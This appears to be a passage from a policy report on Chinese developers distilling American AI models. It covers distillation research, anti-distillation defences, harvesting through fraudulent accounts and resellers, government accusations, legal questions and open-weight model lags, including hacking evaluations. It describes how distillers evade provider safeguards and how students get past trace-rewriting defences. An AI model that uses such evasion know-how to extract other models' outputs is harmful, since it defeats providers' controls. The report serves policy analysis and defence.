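| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 800,000 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
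| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher of the R1-Distill models) | | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The scores for the smaller students come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI describes these students as trained on R1's full probabilities, but Muennighoff and colleagues and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describe ordinary fine-tuning on text. If the students were fine-tuned on text, a customer of any model that shows its reasoning could have trained students the same way.

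When s1 had to think longer, it solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems, one fewer than its teacher. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models can do better with more thinking whether or not they have been distilled, so the first jump in the table, from 26.7% to 50.0%, is the fairer measure of what the 1,000 examples did. The examples can't have contained much new mathematics, and the automatic grader marked only 54% of their answers correct. More likely, they taught the model to work at length with knowledge it already had.

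The science scores fit that explanation. The largest R1 student closed about 86% of the gap between the standard 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and R1 on AIME, but only 58% on GPQA, a science test that depends more on knowledge. Size also matters, since the 1.5-billion-parameter student had the same training data but solved well under half as many AIME problems as the largest one.

### Strong students and stronger teachers

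Busbridge and colleagues looked for general rules by training students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's budget was limited and a teacher already existed or would have other uses. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always caught up. A developer who buys answers from a foreign model meets the second condition, since someone else has paid to train the teacher. But these experiments used the teacher's full probabilities and covered only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of general text.

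They also found a capacity gap, in which a teacher is so much more capable than the student that the student copies it badly and ends up worse than it would with a weaker teacher. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *ForkLeft* (2026) tested students that write by diffusion, refining many words at once. With a stronger teacher, the average gain of a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 2.9 to 4.9 percentage points, and that of an 8-billion-parameter student rose from 1.5 to 3.2, so the stronger student gained less from the same teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the effect varied from task to task, and that a few students got worse with any teacher. According to Lambert, the best teacher in practice is often a smaller, unexpected model. That would weaken a policy of withholding only the newest models, because older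 or open-weight ones may teach nearly as well.

A student model can outperform its teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on six tests, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8%. *Dr. OPD* (2026) combined imitation with rewards for correct final answers, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student outperformed a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Both studies used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher's probabilities show, token by token, where the teacher would have differed. In the first study, the student remained below its teacher when trained with the plain version of this method.

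On-policy methods need the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, so they suit developers who hold the teacher's weights. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation, including on-policy distillation, as widely used in training the year's leading models. A Chinese developer can use its own models or any open-weight model as the teacher, but usually not a closed American model.

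On a narrow task, even bare outputs can be enough to train a model that matches a leading one. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) used only scores from five proprietary models to train an 8-billion-parameter student to predict which parts of a document readers would pay attention to. The student did about as well as the best of the five.

Evidence conflicts on whether imitation or reinforcement learning works better for small models. DeepSeek got better small models by distilling R1 than by running the same reinforcement learning on them directly. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that distilled students never beat copies of the same model trained by reinforcement learning, even when the teacher had eight tries at each question and the student saw only correct solutions. R1 was probably a much stronger teacher relative to its students,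 which may explain the difference. Developers can also combine the two methods. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), building the teacher's preferences into reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone.

### What hiding the reasoning prevents

Companies that sell access to their models now often hide the models' reasoning or replace it with a short summary, partly to stop distillation. Small students do much worse at maths when they train without the reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student scored 57.7% on school maths problems after training on full reasoning and 5.2% after training on final answers only. Two other small students scored 4% and 6% without the reasoning.

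Low scores like these don't prove that hiding a model's reasoning works, because they partly reflect damage from the training. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 answers from a larger one. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 when it saw the worked steps and 31.4% when Jiang removed them. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that the same model scores 71.2% with no distillation. The two studies may have tested it a little differently, but it seems that Jiang's teacher taught the student no new maths, and that the bare answers trained it to stop working through problems. A developer who noticed this would leave those examples out.

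However, Jiang's student model wrote programs just as well after he removed the explanations from the answers, because a finished program contains most of the work that went into it. Paraphrasing the answers, another defence, had no consistent effect. When Jiang replaced 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones, the student got worse at conversation, but its maths and coding barely changed.

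Developers can also rewrite a model's reasoning to make it harder to learn from. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that this weakened students of up to 32 billion parameters. But Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, point out that most such tests assume a student that treats every example alike. Their student scored roughly 50% higher against the leading defences when it gave more weight to the most useful examples.

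Summaries fall in between. Allouah and colleagues' student learned something from them, but Zhang and colleagues found that training on answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cut their Qwen student's MATH-500 score from 71.2% to 19.8%. Zhang and colleagues still showed that hiding the reasoning reduces the transfer of ability without stopping it. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't protect grades, rankings, written tasks or code, where the developer wants the visible answer.

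### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each answer ran to 5,000 tokens, the total would be

16 million × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens

That is about twenty times what DeepSeek used to train its small R1 students, by Epoch AI's estimate. Generating a token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter (each weight the model uses for that token). Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so 100 billion active parameters is a guess. It gives

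80 billion × 2 × 100 billion = 1.6 × 10^22 operations

A training run of 10^26 operations is about 6,000 times larger, so producing all the answers takes under 0.02% as much compute.

The share stays small under more generous assumptions. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion in total, which raises the share to at most 0.08%. The original calculation also leaves out the computing needed to read the prompts. If the prompts were ten times as long as the answers, including it would raise the original share to about 0.18%.

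The answers are also cheap. Zhang and colleagues give OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 mini as $4.50 per million output tokens, so 80 billion would cost $360,000. Their own 10,000 queries cost $173, and at that rate 16 million would cost about $277,000. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and each extra dollar per million tokens for a flagship model would add $80,000 to the bill. Customers also pay for reasoning tokens they never see and so can't use for training. Even so, the answers would cost far less than a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

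A control based on the amount of compute therefore can't detect this flow. Spread over six months, the work would occupy about ten H100s running at 10% of their peak speed, while the November rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760. If a government lowered the threshold, the rule would cover thousands of ordinary business customers long before it covered this work.

Counting operations also has a more basic problem, which is that it measures the compute used to generate an answer but does not measure how useful the answer is for training another model. Generating the answer takes a tiny part of the compute that made it possible, because the developer used most of that compute earlier, to train the teacher and run the experiments behind it. Detecting distillation requires looking at who is asking, what they ask for and how often, and the provider is usually best placed to do that.

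### The compute a student still needs

To make use of another model's answers, a developer needs a model to train on them. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, has 37 billion active parameters, so one pass over the 80 billion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, or 16 hours on 760 H100s at 40% of peak. But DeepSeek first had to train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary text, 185 times as many, and chip controls can still limit that earlier stage.

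Chip controls also constrain reinforcement learning, where the student has to learn mostly from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and Interconnects points out that the developer can't buy them from another model. Research takes still more compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of the research compute at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, therefore treats measures against distillation as a complement to chip controls.

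Some developers think that outsiders overrate answers bought from another model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes them as a convenient start and credits reinforcement learning with the real leaps in ability. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is good evidence for this. DeepSeek trained it from V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning examples, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost level with R1. The evidence is imperfect, though, because DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

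CNAS replies that the two stages reinforce each other. A student that starts with good examples can solve more of the practice problems, so it has more successes to learn from. That seems right, and it means distillation helps most where a student would otherwise fail nearly every problem. Lambert's example is a research-level physics test on which American models are far ahead.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Part of the evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training method. Savings measured on a single test can be much larger, but they are much less informative. According to CNAS, nobody has measured the effect on a leading Chinese model because that would mean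 training the same model twice, with and without the bought answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

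## Distillation of US models by Chinese developers

Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February 2026. By September it had reported nearly 200 million, and three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. There is good evidence, some of it in Chinese developers' own papers, that they train on the answers of American models. It is much harder to establish how much they do this, or whether they broke any law.

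### The accusations

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In passages of the memo quoted by The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees working out how to reach its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. It said the employees had also written code to collect answers automatically for distillation.

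Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On average, that is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not stand out for a working programmer. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the developers went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with other customers' traffic. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which had the same narrow prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

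Anthropic traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the collection was still under way. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check any of this because Anthropic has not published the records. Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to Mahmood (2026), who testified to the House committee in April.

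On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, signed a White House memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US models, according to the Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026). He also conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. This is consistent with distillation experiments, in which student models usually scored below their teachers on broad tests even when they matched them on a narrow one.

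The government made a stronger claim in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. For example, the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

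The advisory is careless in places. It lists the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, but it could not have distilled GPT-5 by the middle of that year. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek's own report explained that it covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the advisory weak evidence for which American models were used to train which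 Chinese ones.

### The figures by company

Anthropic kept counting after February. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported. Its September report attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them, shown here with the February ones:

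| Developer | Published | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | | over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | February | | over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | February | | over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
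| Z.AI (Zhipu) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, in line with the "nearly 200 million" in Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of that, but the companies' totals cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek has the second-highest daily rate, more than half of Alibaba's. Its count also changed the most. DeepSeek made up a very small part of the February total, but in July it exceeded its entire February count about every four hours.

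If each of the 190 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, as in the earlier estimate for 16 million exchanges, the total would be 950 billion tokens. Under the same guess about the model's size, generating them would take about 0.2% of the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations. At an assumed $25 per million tokens for a flagship model, the answers would cost about $24 million, which is no longer trivial. The agencies found that the developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them, so the developers probably paid less.

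Some of these exchanges may not have been distillation. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which is direct use, and a busy engineering team can generate many requests. Begeek reports that a campaign linked to Moonshot had Claude analyse surveillance camera images. Moonshot might have wanted the results as training data, or it might only have wanted the images analysed. Anthropic says the prompts it attributed to distillation looked different from normal use, but where the traffic is mixed, any count depends on how Anthropic classifies it.

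The counts also don't measure how much any model improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February were far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but many of DeepSeek's had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning or write out reasoning step by step. Training on a thousand well-chosen reasoning examples was enough to improve the s1 model a great deal. Other DeepSeek exchanges had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics.

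### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Almost all of these figures come from one company's private records. Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government papers, for an investigation published on 17 November and carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies had developed software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepared material for training smaller domestic models.

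Some of the documents specify which OpenAI models the researchers used and how. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then training a smaller model to do the planning.

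The Alibaba paper is probably the most awkward evidence for the accused companies, because it doesn't depend on an American company's account of its own logs. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Alibaba develops competing models. Alibaba's researchers evidently saw nothing to hide, and their openness also supports the Chinese argument that this was normal research practice.

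However, published documents can't settle the larger accusations. Companies don't write papers about buying access through fraudulent accounts, so the review is unlikely to reveal whether they did. The 300 documents can't show what share of Chinese models depend on American output either, because nobody knows how many comparable projects didn't use it. The examples are also small. At the rate in Anthropic's September figures, Alibaba's operators made 10,750 exchanges about every ten minutes.

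The evidence on the government's role is similarly limited. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but the documents do not instruct companies to distil American models. A factory using a small model distilled from a large Chinese one would serve the policy just as well.

### How Beijing and the companies answered

The companies have answered very little of this in public. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. None of the three companies in Anthropic's February post had replied when TechInformed published its report. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong did not respond to Reuters about the documents in November. DeepSeek has admitted that V3's training data contained answers by OpenAI's models, but this doesn't prove the accusations against it, because anyone who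 trains on the public web will pick up some of these answers without buying access.

In July, China's commerce ministry countered that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. This is a fair reply to objections to distillation itself, but a weaker one to the accusations about how Chinese companies got access to US models. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so a developer can usually train on their output without hiding its identity or evading a ban.

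The ministry responded to the September advisory within a day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called the claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The dispute was now part of wider bargaining, and the reply came before planned talks between the two governments, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

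Chinese officials were more flexible in private. US Commerce Department officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but was open to acting against actual theft. It made no concrete commitments.

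### What the providers changed

Anthropic at first used software to detect suspicious patterns, checked new accounts more strictly and worked on making its models' answers less useful for training. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that by October, new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives an equivalent range for reasoning tokens, "10 to 100 times lower".

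*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes how the safeguards work. Anthropic restricts who can read or alter the stored reasoning of its newer models. It uses classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to find and block attempts to extract that reasoning. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has again charged for requests it blocks. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data.

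A 90 to 99% fall in harvested data need not reduce what student models learn by the same proportion. In Anthropic's test, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap would be large between rival models, but the weaker student was still a good programmer. This fits the earlier finding that a finished program contains most of the work that went into it. Anthropic also can't measure extraction that it fails to detect, so the estimated fall is probably too large if some distillers have found methods that are harder to detect.

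There is some sign that the safeguards have had an effect outside Anthropic. An unnamed source said they had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The defences have forced some honest developers to update their software, and the classifiers wrongly block up to one harmless request in a thousand, which the customer now pays for. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The company complains that the industry's incentives discourage such defences, because they are expensive and distillers are paying customers. It wants other developers to adopt similar defences, since distillers will otherwise move to whichever strong model is easiest to copy.

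The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers altered, less useful answers. This looks like a poor idea, since wrong answers did little damage to the maths and coding abilities of Jiang's student model. Altered answers would also harm ordinary customers suspected by mistake, who might never find out, whereas they would notice a blocked request.

### Sharing information

A company sees only the requests that reach its own systems, so a developer that spreads its collection of model outputs across several providers may not stand out to any of them. In February Anthropic began sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and it says industry partners helped confirm some of its attributions. NSTM-4 committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies, and the September advisory was a public step toward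 this. The advisory recommends that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers routinely compare records.

So far, some companies have been named and some accounts have probably been closed faster as a result. The more important change for government leverage may be in what officials can learn. If companies regularly pass indicators to the security agencies, the government gets part of the panopticon effect without a licensing rule or a new statute. It would still see only what the companies choose to report, and they have more reason to report a Chinese competitor than a good customer.

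### What Washington has done

NSTM-4 imposed no penalty. The Next Web describes it as a policy memorandum that commits the government to exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. IAPS argued that the memorandum needed specific accountability mechanisms and a link to chip access, so that a company caught distilling would find it harder to get advanced chips. The November rule on rented chips tightened access for every company headquartered in China, whether or not it had distilled US models, so a developer gains nothing under the rule by stopping.

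Congress has considered a more targeted penalty. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April, would have the government assess attacks on American models and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, the day before Kratsios signed his memorandum, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The committee vote has no legal effect on the accused companies. Even if the bill became law, the president would still have to decide whether to impose sanctions and how far to provoke Beijing.

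The administration has already faced that kind of decision over the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

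Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, explains that the case for listing DeepSeek rested on its contribution to China's military and intelligence services. Listing would therefore not have punished it for distillation. It might not have stopped distillation either, because by the reasoning of BIS's 2014 opinion, a listed company could still buy ordinary model access without a licence. It would be up to American providers to keep the company out, as Anthropic already tries to do.

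By the end of November, Anthropic's own safeguards had the clearest measured effect on the flow of answers. The government contributed mainly by publicly naming companies and lending its authority to the accusations.

### Theft, broken contract or ordinary practice

American officials call the distillation theft, while the Chinese commerce ministry calls it an ordinary technique. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's February post as alleging a violation of "corporate law", but in the post Anthropic accuses the three companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which it uses to make smaller versions of its own models.

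Breach of contract is the easiest case to make, because a customer who opens an account promises not to train competing models on the answers. But a developer that buys access from a reseller may never have accepted those terms. The provider might then have a good claim against the reseller and a harder one against the developer. It would also have to enforce any judgment in China.

Whether distillation is theft of intellectual property depends partly on what the developer took. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so a model's unedited answers probably have no copyright. OpenAI's terms also give the customer any rights that exist in the output. Trade secret law may fit better. It treats misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the use of false accounts could matter a great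 deal. The provider would still need a secret, and an answer that any customer can buy is hard to call secret. The model's hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate because the provider deliberately withholds it.

The legal strength of the accusation depends mostly on how the developer obtained the model's output. A developer that openly buys output and trains on it may have breached a contract, while one that uses false identities and extracts text the provider has hidden has done something closer to what officials mean by theft. The agencies group both kinds of conduct together when they list an open-weight model beside Claude.

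It is also awkward for American developers to advocate strict rules about training data. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI since 2023 over the use of its articles, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. On that principle, American developers can consistently complain about false accounts, but it is harder for them to argue that learning from someone else's output is wrong in itself.

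They have a commercial interest in the outcome too. Chinese developers sell strong models cheaply or give them away, and rules against distillation would slow these competitors. Anthropic also supports chip controls and cites distillation in defending them. In its February post, it argues that Chinese progress depends significantly on American models, so the progress is not evidence that the controls have failed. This inference is reasonable if distillation contributes as much as Anthropic thinks. But Anthropic also claims that extracting capabilities "at scale requires access to advanced chips", which is only partly true because the distiller needs its own chips only for training. Collecting the answers beforehand takes little more than an account and some storage.

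Self-interested accusations can still be true, and Anthropic's refusal of paid traffic suggests that it takes the problem seriously. But the self-interest is a good reason to want evidence from other sources, which makes the Chinese papers useful despite their small numbers.

Broad rules could also harm open research outside China. A law against unapproved distillation would make it uncertain whether researchers could do studies like s1 and *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which provide public evidence that any sensible policy depends on. Many open datasets also contain text written by proprietary models, often without a record of which model wrote what, so a small laboratory might be unable to show that it had complied. Academic researchers are already affected, because Anthropic tightened its checks on educational and security-research accounts after finding that distillers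 often exploited them.

A narrower law could apply only to false identities, evasion of access limits and extraction of hidden reasoning. It would not affect most university research and would be much easier to defend against China's charge of a double standard. But it would not cover a company that bought a model's answers openly, as Alibaba's researchers may well have done for their 2025 paper.

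## How far rented chips and distillation have narrowed the gap

Until the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers could rent American chips abroad without a licence and collect millions of answers from American models. The best Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to seven months, a smaller gap than China's own supply of chips would suggest. A smaller gap is expected if rented chips and distillation helped substantially, but it is much harder to say how much of the narrowing they explain.

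### Three months or seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open-weight model a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since scored 368.

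The figure depends heavily on the date. The lag was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, and 64 days on 4 November, when it published the weights. Even though the model stays the same, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops, sometimes a long way. DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a related index. DeepSeek released R1 the following month, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind.

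An average over several months is steadier than a single measurement. Epoch AI found that on its general index, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models using a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

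Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got different answers for short and long jobs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Two Chinese models appear both in those tests and in the general comparison that gave the figure for DeepSeek V3, so the same model can be followed across the measures:

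| Lag behind closed models | General index | Short cyber tasks | Long network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 months | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | more than 7 months |

AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long task on track. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open models, which it made no special effort to tune.

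### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Raschka estimates that it was 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. They used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets partial credit for steps such as reproducing a crash. A full exploit must make the target run any code the attacker chooses.

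| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the attempts.

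These results show a wide gap, but they can't be converted into months, so they can't be compared directly with the other figures. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. As Woodward and Rogoyski observe, the comparison is therefore with versions that ordinary customers can't buy. They add that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, so the models might not do as well against a real company.

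The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains why K3 looks strong on general tests but weak on tests of attacking computers. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about such attacks, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of programming and general knowledge but very little about exploits. This explanation fits K3 well.

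Distillation explains GLM-5.3 less well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that Z.AI's model could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Anthropic had let only selected defenders use Mythos Preview, so Z.AI is unlikely to have collected many of its answers. It may not have needed many, because a program can check whether an exploit works by running it, which makes the skill well suited to reinforcement learning once a model is good at ordinary programming. Restricting access to Mythos Preview may have slowed Chinese developers in this area, but by no more than a few months.

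### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement is about the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public questions and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model towards public questions or train on them by accident, and both are less likely with private questions. Distillation could produce the same pattern if developers collect answers mostly on the kinds of problem in public tests.

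The same gap can also look small in test scores but larger in months. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a scale that SemiAnalysis built from several tests, close to the 95.5 scored by GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

All the lags given in months are measured from a model's release date. Raschka points out that American developers may have had models at the same level for some time before that, so their true lead is probably longer. If they start holding back their best models for safety reasons, the published gap will shrink even if Chinese developers make no progress.

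Three months is therefore a fair estimate of the gap for everyday work, and six or seven is better for long, difficult jobs in a field where providers restrict their answers. Older official and policy estimates are near the top of that range. IAPS cites a British government assessment from spring 2026 that put the gap at about eight months. The gap seems to have narrowed, since AISI's comparable figure for most of 2025 was six to ten months.

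### What happened in the autumn

Renting chips and distilling models both became more difficult within a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to distil, and the US rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. A week later, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Business Times that two Chinese developers were struggling.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but two people told Reuters that it missed that date. One of them blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person thought the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

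Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, adds that this would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. The safeguards had already slowed Moonshot's work, according to one person familiar with the company, and it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. It was also looking for chips to rent in Europe, although the rule applies there too above its threshold.

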